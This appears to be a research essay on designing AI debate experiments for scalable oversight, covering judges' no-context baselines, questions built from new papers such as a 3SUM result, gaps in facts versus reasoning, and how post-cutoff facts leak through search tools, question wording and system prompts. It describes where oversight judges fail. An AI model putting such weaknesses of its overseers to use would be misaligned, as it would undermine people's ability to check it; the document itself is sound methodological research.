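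The same bias appears when an experimenter keeps the questions that the judge answered wrongly. Suppose a judge guesses on 100 two-option questions and gets 50 wrong. If it guesses again on those 50, it will get about 25 right, so its accuracy on them rises from zero to 50% without any debate. Sun and colleagues selected their post-cutoff claims partly this way, keeping true claims that a model had rejected without evidence. Some of the later acceptances may therefore be due to unstable verdicts rather than the evidence.

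### How well models forecast now

The baseline of 80% was an assumption about favourites. How close a real judge comes to it depends on its forecasting ability, and models have quickly become better forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

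A live Metaculus contest that uses current human forecasts produced similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Most of the strongest systems are specialised, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models only about six months behind them.

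These results overstate what a judge could infer in a no-context test, where it does not get recent news or market prices. ForecastBench systems may use search and other tools, and Cassi's system retrieves recent information before it forecasts. Systems also receive the current market price for market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price.

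Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models in a situation closer to a judge's. They gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no documents or search tool, and asked for a probability for each. About half of the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025. The table gives the Brier scores for these newer questions and for the political ones among them.

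| Model | Stated or estimated cutoff | All newer questions | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.189 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.192 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

A forecaster that always gave the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216. This score equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is that share, so one of the two answers was right about 68% of the time. Opus 4.1 improved on this score by 15%, so it could infer a little from the questions. The fairest evidence comes from Opus 4.1 and the Qwen models, because many of the questions had resolved before Sonnet 4.6's cutoff. Politics covers at most 64 questions per model, too few to rank the models or to say much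 about elections.

Li, Li and Cong also split the Brier score into three parts, which helps isolate trend inference. For Claude Opus on the newer questions, the parts give 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The first number is the calibration error, the second is the resolution, and the third depends only on how evenly the outcomes were divided. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions that turn out "yes" from those that turn out "no", and it is zero for a judge that can infer nothing about individual questions.

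The models may be able to infer more than these scores suggest. All four Claude models scored slightly worse on questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, before their cutoffs, so the bare prompt probably did not draw out everything they knew. A judge that reasons at length before answering could do better.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. It examined what the answers implied about who would win and how they changed when developers updated the models. It also found that the answers varied with demographic details in the prompt. The no-context test and the debate should therefore use the same model version and prompt.

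Better forecasting shrinks the knowledge gap even if the judge learns no new facts, because its no-context accuracy moves closer to the accuracy it can reach with evidence. But newer models do not always forecast better without evidence. The larger Qwen model improved on the smaller one by 0.024, while neither of the newer Claude models improved on its predecessor. Better reasoning also cannot supply information that did not yet exist, such as the Centre Party's decision to change sides.

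### Making the answer harder to infer

One remedy is to ask for a number or a name. A judge is unlikely to guess the exact number of seats a party won, but some numbers hardly change between elections. Turnout in Sweden's 2026 election was 84.9%, according to Valmyndigheten's *Valresultat fastställt i 2026 års riksdagsval* (2026). In 2022 it was 84.2%, so a judge that repeated the old figure would miss by only 0.7 points. The experimenter must decide how close an answer has to be, and must use the final figure, since early ones can differ from it. IEP Berlin's early report put turnout at 80.3%.

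Much of the benefit disappears in a debate, because the judge again has two options. If the debaters argue over whether the Social Democrats won 28% or 36%, a judge that can recall the 2025 poll will tend to pick the wrong answer. If the options are 28% and 20%, it will tend to pick the right one. The experimenter can therefore raise or lower no-context accuracy by changing the false number. Using false numbers above and below the truth equally often would reduce this problem, but the judge could still use the polls on individual questions.

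Offering several answers lowers the score from guessing. With five equally plausible answers, guessing scores 20%, so a debate can add up to 80 percentage points. Implausible answers do not help. In Sweden, for example, eight parties won seats, but only one had a realistic chance of coming first. Plausible answers take work to write, and each may need its own debater. If two debaters defend only two of the five answers, the judge can ignore the other three, and guessing scores 50% again.

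An easier remedy is to keep all the questions and subtract each judge's no-context accuracy from its accuracy after the debate. This takes only one extra run and accounts for differences between judges, but it doesn't create more room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the available room makes judges easier to compare, but the result is less certain for better forecasters. Suppose a debate corrects half of each judge's errors on 100 questions and causes no new ones. The 95% range around that 50% is about 28% to 72% for a judge that started at 80% accuracy, with 20 errors to correct, and 36% to 64% for one that started at 50%, with 50 errors.

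The experimenter can also use a second model with the same cutoff to remove questions whose answers are easy to infer. It is better to remove the questions on which this model is confident, whether or not it is right, than to remove every question it answers correctly. Selecting by confidence does not depend on the outcomes, while selecting by correctness would leave too many upsets. Suppose the 100 elections include 60 one-sided contests, of which favourites won 56, and 40 close ones, of which they won 24. Keeping only the close contests lowers the baseline from 80% to 60%. It leaves as many elections as the balanced set, and a judge that gives these favourites a 60% chance is still well calibrated. However, the results apply only to close contests, and the experimenter needs a large collection to find enough of them.

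A second model from the judge's own family may find more of the questions whose answers the judge can infer than a model from another family would. Li, Li and Cong found that the models' squared errors on the newer questions had an average correlation of 0.75 between Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. But these correlations are weak evidence about filtering, because two models that gave every question a 30% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without inferring anything. Li, Li and Cong attribute the agreement partly to such cautious forecasts. The Claude and Qwen models also had different cutoffs, so the experiment does not show how well a filter with a matching cutoff would work.

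Even a good filter can miss questions the judge can easily answer. The experimenter should still measure the judge's no-context accuracy on the remaining questions, but should not drop the ones it happens to get right.

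## New research papers: missing facts and missing ability

New research papers supply post-cutoff questions whose answers a judge can't infer from opinion polls. A paper also contains an argument for its conclusions, which debaters can quote and a judge can check. An experimenter can therefore use a paper to test what happens when a judge lacks a fact and when it has the facts but struggles to reason about them.

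### Three questions from one paper

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems. Most current judges have earlier training cutoffs.

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook methods take about *n*³ steps. After decades of small speedups, researchers hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent by a fixed amount. The paper lowers the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

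For a million numbers, the lower exponent saves about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous constant factors would outweigh that. The result matters because the hypotheses ruled out even a tiny fixed reduction in the exponent, and researchers had used them as evidence that many other problems were hard.

Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm and later verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. So an experimenter has a reliable answer key without waiting for journal reviewers.

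The table gives three questions that an experimenter could build from the paper.

| Question | True answer | False answer | Judge's likely starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a computer solve 3SUM with an exponent below 2? | Yes | No | A firm belief in "no" |
| Which exponent did the paper give for 3SUM? | 1.9992 | 1.9982 | No belief about the figure |
| Is 4¹⁸ × *n*^0.941 smaller than *n* once *n* is large enough? | Yes | No | Able to work it out |

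A judge is likely to hold this belief firmly. Bill Gasarch's 2026 post on the Computational Complexity blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, reproduces a text he wrote about two years earlier that calls both hypotheses "widely believed". *All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Few Weights per Node* (Abboud, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes APSP as hypothesised to need cubic time. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, which Vassilevska Williams herself co-wrote with Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and others, calls the 3SUM hypothesis central to the field. A model that learned from such texts has good reason to answer "no", though only a no-context test would show how firmly a particular judge holds the belief.

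The exponent question needs careful wording. The figure 1.9992 applies to a deterministic algorithm for whole numbers. For real numbers, the same paper gives a randomised algorithm with an exponent of 1.998. Later the same month, *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) lowered the deterministic exponent to 1.9945, a saving about seven times the original. A question about "the best known exponent" would therefore have had two right answers within October. The question also reveals that the exponent fell, so the experimenter should ask about the hypothesis in a separate session.

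The inequality comes from a part of the proof about real numbers. A judge can check it without having heard of the result, because *n* eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of *n*^0.941. Some other steps are poor choices because they are old. For example, the proof uses a rearrangement that Michael Fredman published in 1976: *a*′ + *b*′ < *a* + *b* exactly when *a*′ − *a* < *b* − *b*′. A judge can derive this but may also remember it.

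A judge can also verify a step without establishing the conclusion. The paper derives the APSP exponent from a saving of 0.00175 on another problem, a third of which carries over to APSP. A judge can confirm that 3 − 0.00175 ÷ 3 is about 2.9994, just under 2.9995, but this doesn't show that the saving of 0.00175 is correct.

### An outdated belief and no belief

A judge with an outdated belief and a judge with no belief both lack the new fact, but the same debate changes their scores differently. Suppose a debate provides evidence that favours the right answer by 4:1. A judge with no belief starts at 50% and should move to 80%. A judge whose outdated belief gives the right answer a 5% chance should move only to about 17%, because the evidence reduces the odds against that answer from 19:1 to 19:4.

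The table shows the probability that each judge gives to the right answer, with the Brier score in brackets.

| Judge | Before the debate | After evidence of 4 to 1 | After evidence of 40 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | 50% (0.25) | 80% (0.04) | 98% (0.001) |
| Outdated belief | 5% (0.90) | 17% (0.68) | 68% (0.10) |

With the weaker evidence, the judge with the outdated belief still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy does not change, but its Brier score improves by 0.22, about as much as the other judge's. With the stronger evidence, it switches to the right answer. On a set of such questions, its accuracy would rise from 0% to 100%, while the accuracy of the judge with no belief would rise from 50% to 100%. Accuracy can therefore hide a debate's benefit to a misinformed judge, or make it look twice as large as the benefit to an uninformed one. Asking the judge for probabilities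 avoids much of this distortion.

Comparisons with consultancy have a similar problem. A judge with a firm outdated belief accepts a consultant who defends the old answer and rejects one who defends the new answer, so it is wrong both times. A judge with no belief that accepts every consultant's answer scores 50%. If a debate only confused the misinformed judge into guessing, its accuracy would rise from 0% in consultancy to 50% without it learning anything. Carro and colleagues' human judges were partly in this position, since many of them began with a false general belief. Some of their improvement may have come from doubting that belief rather than following the arguments.

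Outdated beliefs are still worth testing because human overseers have them too. The experimenter should report these questions separately and include assumptions that turned out to be true, since otherwise a judge could score well by calling every established assumption false. One example from Gasarch's post is the Unique Games Conjecture, which he was glad to see proved after three of his other favourite assumptions had been disproved.

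### Working out a result without reading it

A model judge is less certain to be ignorant of a theorem published after its training cutoff than of the result of an election held after it. Voters had not yet decided the election when training ended, but the theorem was already true, and a capable judge might prove it.

In October 2026, an experimenter tested how close two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, could get to the 3SUM result. The experimenter gave them unpublished notes from 2023 describing a possible approach, a 1982 paper on matrix multiplication, and a paper that set out related conjectures. The experimenter told them not to use the internet or earlier chats and asked them to refute the conjectures. Fable did so in about 20 minutes and Opus in 27. After a second request, both found a fast algorithm for a problem about triangles in networks. Combined with known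 methods, this algorithm refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses.

The experimenter then asked whether the two hypotheses were false. Both models concluded that both were false, but doubted their own work because the result seemed implausible. An outdated belief can therefore persist even after a model has derived evidence against it, so a judge might also resist a debater's sound argument.

The models had a lot of help. The experimenter asked them to refute the conjectures, which revealed that the conjectures were false, and chose the documents and the order of the steps after seeing the finished proof. When the experimenter left out the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts, and in one attempt Fable concluded that this route probably would not lead to a refutation. The successes also come from a single run of each model. The experiment shows that a debater's quotations could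 contain enough for a strong judge to finish the proof, but not that a judge would predict the result from the question alone. The no-context test should give the judge as much time to reason as it will have in the debate, so that the experimenter does not credit the debate with what the judge could have worked out alone.

A judge can infer some experimental results in new papers from publishing trends. Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the older ones, so a judge asked whether it did can often answer "yes" from this pattern alone. The result is harder to infer when a paper compares two new methods or two versions of the same method.

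### What hidden facts leave untested

An information gap is only one of the difficulties overseers will face. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning and creativity, as well as factual knowledge. They argue that experiments should ideally include such differences in ability. A judge that does well when it lacks only a fact may still fail to follow a difficult proof.

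They tested this in 2024 on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that helped answer the question. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models served as judges. The table compares debate with judges answering unaided on the five text tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge.

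| Judge | Effect of debate on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant, because both models were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them to some extent. Debate helped these judges little or not at all, although it had clearly helped both when the article was hidden. On the remaining task, which included images, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

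Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, and 11 of those failures came from the judge's own logical errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this criticism. The other 12 debates concerned common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and only one required verified outside information to settle. An experiment that tests only missing facts would reveal little about the logical errors.

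All these models are now old, and newer ones reason much better. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that debate could help a weak judge even when nothing was hidden, but only in three of five model pairings. Their critic could agree or disagree with a stronger model's solution, whereas Kenton and colleagues' debaters had to argue for opposing answers.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic classified solutions better than the judge could without help. In those pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic came within three points of the critic's own. In the other two, the critic had practically no advantage. The researchers had first considered an obvious explanation for the split, that models find it easier to check an answer than to produce one. But this was true of the stronger model in all five pairings, with accuracy of 60% to 74% when solving problems and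 76% to 91% when checking solutions, so it could not explain why debate helped in only three.

The judges also differed in how often they did their own checking. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had checked in at least 91% of the debates in the three successful pairings. The judge gpt-oss-20B checked in 82% of the full consultancies but only 31% of the full debates. Hearing a critic seems to have made it check less. Both unsuccessful pairings lacked a better critic and had a judge that checked less, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

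In one successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram with *n* points, whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The program wrongly accepted totals that were too small. Without the critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, the judge tried three points and a requested total of 3, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, contrast this with a case where the critic correctly warned that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

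The inequality from the 3SUM paper could test a judge in the same way. Suppose the debater on the wrong side sets *n* to 1,000. The left-hand side is then about 46 trillion, so the inequality fails. The opponent replies that the paper assumes *n* is larger than some fixed constant, and that the inequality holds once *n* passes roughly 10¹⁸³. Both debaters have made true statements, so the judge must understand that the claim concerns large values of *n* to decide between them, and no extra fact about the paper will give it that understanding.

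Such questions should ask about the step itself as well as the final result. Elasky and colleagues collected mathematical olympiad problems from the preceding months and found that models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic could therefore expose a real error in the reasoning behind a correct answer. If the judge is scored only on the answer, a better critic may lower the judge's score.

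### Keeping the two gaps apart

Information gaps are still useful despite the objection about ability. An experimenter who varies only what the judge has read can attribute a change in the judge's accuracy to the missing information, and can use a strong model as the judge. If a weak judge that has not read the paper decides a debate about it wrongly, the experimenter cannot tell whether the judge needed more facts or better reasoning.

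New papers make it possible to measure both gaps on the same questions. The experimenter would run four versions of each debate:

| | Judge cannot read the paper | Judge can read the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | Tests missing facts | Upper limit |
| Weak judge | Tests both together | Tests missing ability |

Kenton and colleagues did something similar with the science questions in GPQA. In one version, the debaters received an expert's explanation that the judge could not see. In the other, nobody received it. Removing the explanation made the task harder for the debaters as well, so the two versions differed in more than the judge's information. By contrast, debaters can read a new paper in all four versions.

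The combined effect may be larger than the sum of the separate ones. A strong judge can make good use of a debater's quotations when it can't read the paper, and a weak judge with the paper can reread it when the debaters are confusing. A weak judge without the paper can do neither, so good results in the top-left and bottom-right cells would not guarantee a good result in the bottom-left one, which most resembles a human overseer's situation.

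The four versions do not suit every question. To answer the exponent question, a weak judge that can read the paper only has to find a number. The inequality question requires nothing from the paper except the condition on *n*, so hiding the rest should make little difference. The hypothesis question is the hardest because a judge with the paper must decide whether to trust a long proof of a claim it would otherwise judge false.

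### When a finding really became public

To decide whether a paper's findings are new to a judge, the experimenter needs to know when they first became available. This is often long before the publication date, because researchers circulate preprints, give talks and publish early versions at conferences.

The reference list in Alman and Vassilevska Williams shows how long the delay can be. One paper on shortest paths appeared at a conference in 2015 and in a journal in 2023. A 2026 conference paper on matrix multiplication had a full version online in August 2025, so a judge with a cutoff at the end of 2025 could have learned its findings from the preprint. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also describe the results of a paper dated 2027. An experimenter should search for the earliest public version and leave several months between the judge's cutoff and that version, since the findings may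 have appeared earlier in a talk or a student's thesis that left no obvious record.

Developers learn of some findings before the public does. Anthropic shared the 3SUM algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and they posted their paper on 5 October. For questions about this result, a judge from another company is safer than a new Claude model, because Anthropic had the proof before anyone else.

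Dates can also make old information look new. Gasarch posted his two-year-old text on 1 November 2026, after the hypotheses had been refuted. He labelled it clearly, but a program that cuts web pages into passages could lose the label and store "widely believed" as a statement from November. A debater defending the old answer could then quote it as current opinion.

An accurate quotation from a new paper can become outdated within weeks. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams reported that they could not improve the general method for *k*-SUM, the version of the problem with *k* numbers instead of three, when *k* is four or more. Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented faster algorithms for every odd *k*. In a debate about the five-number version, the side defending the old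 hypothesis could quote the October paper accurately and still be wrong. The judge would need to see the date of each quotation, and the experimenter would need to check for later papers before finalizing the answer key.

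## Leaks through search tools and supplied text

A judge's weights don't contain facts that postdate its training, but the judge may still read them somewhere. In a debate, the experimenter wants the judge to learn some of these facts from the debaters. When both debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot see, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a fact that either debater presents from the text is intended evidence, because the opponent can check and answer it. The same fact is a leak if the judge finds it with its own search tool or can work it out from the question.

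Debaters can leak facts as well. Suppose they receive news from before an election and argue over who will win. A debater whose training data includes the result may state it, and the judge no longer has to weigh the evidence. A debater may also mention that it has to defend the wrong answer, or quote text from a web page that includes the headline of a newer story.

### Old pages with new facts

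An experimenter could give the judge a search tool that returns only older pages, so it can look up background but not the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo are good enough for this. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they had a model write 10 to 20 searches and requested pages from before the day the question opened. This gave roughly 100 pages per question. The model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

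| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave at least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| gave major evidence or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A judge that reads only five results per question would encounter fewer leaks than these figures suggest, because a question counted as leaked if even one of about 100 pages contained a leak.

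El Lahib and colleagues found four ways that later facts leaked into search results. One question, which opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of launches that dated from 2017 but that its owners had updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later facts, but a box of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about new NATO members, it returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland's entry in 2023. In the fourth case, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer from the omission that none had started by 2024.

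To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that gave major evidence or the answer. This shows how much leaks can help, but it overstates the average effect of a faulty date filter. The researchers used only questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer, and they removed the many clean pages that would normally appear with it. The same model found the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have missed some leaks when checking the pages that it would also have missed when forecasting.

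Newer search services have the same problem. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four services returned for open prediction-market questions in September 2026. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches for 60 questions, with each service's date filter set to the time of the last recording. Gemini 3.8 Flash then used the filtered results to forecast the outcomes.

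| Service | Outcome revealed, no filter | Outcome revealed, date filter | Brier score, date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

Gemini scored 0.224 with the results that Tavily had returned before the outcomes. The fourth service, Parallel, had no filter to exclude later pages. Exa's filter removed results with a later date but let through the 61% that had no date.

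In El Lahib and colleagues' test, the share of Google pages with later information fell from 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 2022 to 27% for those opened in 2025. They suggest the share fell because newer pages have had less time to change. Recent questions can still leak, because a search for news about a match, for example, will find the score as soon as someone publishes it. In *ForecastGym*, most questions leaked even though the last recordings came only shortly before the events.

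### Search rankings, question wording and hidden instructions

Even an old page that hasn't been changed can give a hint, because the search engine chose it using what people know now. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The top results are about US politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently features the city's virology institute. A judge comparing two little-known candidates could guess who won from which one dominates the results.

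A search tool that stores data from earlier use can leak in a similar way. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) points out that an experimenter can freeze every document at a past date and still let the tool learn from searches people made after that date.

The choice of questions can leak the answer even when the model is given no documents. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows the question was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is "no". *Pitfalls* found this flaw in at least 3.8% of one published set of forecasting questions and 10% of another. One of the questions was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The set included only questions that had resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be "yes".

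Questions written from news reports can also give away their answers through their wording. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened. *Pitfalls* reports that a small language model from 2021, trained on questions of this kind and given no documents, answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which people had written in advance, it got only 55% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

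The background and rules that accompany a question can also contain the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a model to check these parts and rewrite any that reveal the answer. The check skips the question's title, so an experimenter would need to examine that separately.

A judge can receive text that the experimenter did not write. Chat services put instructions before the user's question, and *Pitfalls* cites a published copy of the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app. They reportedly mentioned that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A judge running in that app would have the result of the 2024 election even if its training data did not include it.

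### Removing leaks with a second model

A model can also read each search result and remove the leaks. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, did this for 61 resolved questions. Their filter model had the answers and removed any item that stated or strongly implied the answer, or that showed a date after the cutoff. For a football match between Coventry and Leicester, for example, it removed a headline with the final score and an interview from two days later.

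They preferred this to a date filter because some pages keep the same address while their content changes. Yahoo Finance's page of past share prices is an old page, but its table includes the latest prices. With their filter on, the scores of five forecasting models fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-5.4's score fell from 64 to 33, compared with 15 without any search. The remaining 18-point gain could come from legitimate background, leaks the filter missed, or both.

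A filter that is given the answer can also distort the evidence. It may remove an old article that correctly predicted the outcome because the article looks like a leak, while keeping an equally confident article that predicted the opposite. In a debate built from the filtered pages, the honest debater could then lose its best evidence. *Pitfalls* describes the opposite distortion. If an article originally pointed to the wrong answer and editors later added the outcome, removing the whole article also removes the misleading evidence.

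### Dating the claims in a model's reasoning

An experimenter can check what a model writes instead of what it reads. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces a method that splits a model's written reasons into single claims and finds the earliest date the public could have known each one. Timeless facts pass automatically, and claims that state the outcome or its consequences count as leaks. For the rest, the method checks the stated date and searches for a better one if that date seems doubtful.

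A leaked claim matters only if it affects the answer. To measure this, the method runs the forecasting model repeatedly with different subsets of the claims. It then calculates each claim's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction score from adding that claim, over every possible order of adding the claims. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total influence:

Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ ÷ Σ |φᵢ|

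Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim leaked and 0 if it did not. Suppose three claims have values of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and only the one with 0.3 leaked. The leakage rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, although only a third of the claims leaked.

In one example, Qwen3.5-35B had to predict, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would face a penalty for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Three of its seven claims dated a legal settlement to late August, but the date check moved it to 29 September. A fourth claim, that Musk had to pay $20 million, revealed the answer. Together these four claims had 46% of the influence. The sorting also labelled three events from August as timeless facts. This is a weakness because claims with that label skip the date check, so a later event mislabelled in the same way would pass.

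Zhang and colleagues used the same checks to build a forecasting system called TimeSPEC. It searches with a date filter, drafts a forecast with reasons, and checks the date of each claim. If any claim leaked, the system runs different searches, writes a new draft and checks again. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

They compared TimeSPEC with three simpler methods. All of them told the model to use only information from before a certain date, as in the tests of instructed ignorance. The table covers 1,942 older questions, whose outcomes the models could have learned in training. Each cell gives the leakage rate, then the Brier score.

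| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Claim checks, no search | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search, no claim checks | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

For Qwen, TimeSPEC kept about two-thirds of the improvement from search while removing most of the measured leakage. Claude gained almost nothing from search, with or without the checks.

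Another 827 questions resolved after all three models' cutoffs, so search was the only source of real leaks. Date-filtered search alone gave leakage rates of 17% to 19%, and TimeSPEC reduced them to between 3% and 4%. Without search, the rates were below 1%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute these cases to invented claims with later dates.

The method can detect only knowledge that appears in a model's written reasons. Li and colleagues' experiment with instructed ignorance showed that these reasons can look free of later facts even when the facts still improve the model's forecasts. This is a serious objection to the results on older questions. It is weaker for post-cutoff questions because the model's weights should not contain the outcome.

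TimeSPEC would not work unchanged for a debate about a recent event, because it would delete the facts that the debaters are supposed to supply. An experimenter could instead check where each claim in the judge's verdict came from. If a claim about the event appears in neither the question nor the transcript, that would suggest that it leaked or that the judge made it up, and its Shapley value would show how much it affected the verdict. This would take a lot of computation, since the method can require up to 1,200 extra runs for one set of reasons.

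### Adjusting a score for leaks

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* estimates how much leaked knowledge improved a model's average score, without examining the model's reasons. The paper proves that this estimate needs an outside reference, because forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate memory of the outcomes from recent background knowledge, however many questions there are.

A second, "clean" model that could not have learned any of the outcomes can serve as a reference. Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.22 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.19 and 0.21 on the same two sets. The tested model's score worsened by 0.07 and the clean model's by 0.02, so the estimated benefit from leaks is 0.05. Adding this to the tested model's score on the older questions gives an adjusted score of 0.20.

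This works only if both models would lose accuracy at the same rate without leaks. With the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, the estimate for a Qwen model rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, which the researchers had chosen for its similar pattern of accuracy over time, they found no significant leak.

The cutoff itself is the other reference point. Background knowledge should fade gradually for events further past the cutoff, while memory of outcomes should stop there, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff suggests a leak. The researchers tested this on their two Qwen copies, only one of which had been given documents stating the outcomes. That copy's error jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. They found no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier.

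The test therefore found the planted leak, but the jump was about twice the true average benefit of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy also learned to favour "no", which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff. The paper therefore does not treat a jump as a direct correction to the whole score. It found no significant jump for four leading models at their own cutoffs when comparing them with other companies' models, though the test could have missed jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. A more closely matched comparison, using forecasts that older GPT models had made before the outcomes, found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5.

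These methods measure leaks from training and assume that the model has no search tool. A natural way to measure search leaks is to compare against a record of what the tool returned before the outcome. In *ForecastGym*, Gemini scored 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results from a later search and 0.224 with the results recorded earlier. Some of the 0.087 difference could come from old pages that Tavily returned only in the later search, but the comparison keeps the model, the questions and the search service the same.

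### Access to search is not knowledge

The experimenter also cannot assume that a judge with a search tool knows the relevant facts. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether eight models with search would notice recent changes that a request did not mention. The changes were deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' cutoffs. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March. The direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book, and a model failed if it recommended him.

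The models almost always found a death when asked directly. Using their own companies' search tools, they did worse on the indirect requests by a median of 27.5 percentage points with long reasoning and 40.5 points with short reasoning. The gaps were smaller for departures from office, at 15.0 and 18.7 points respectively.

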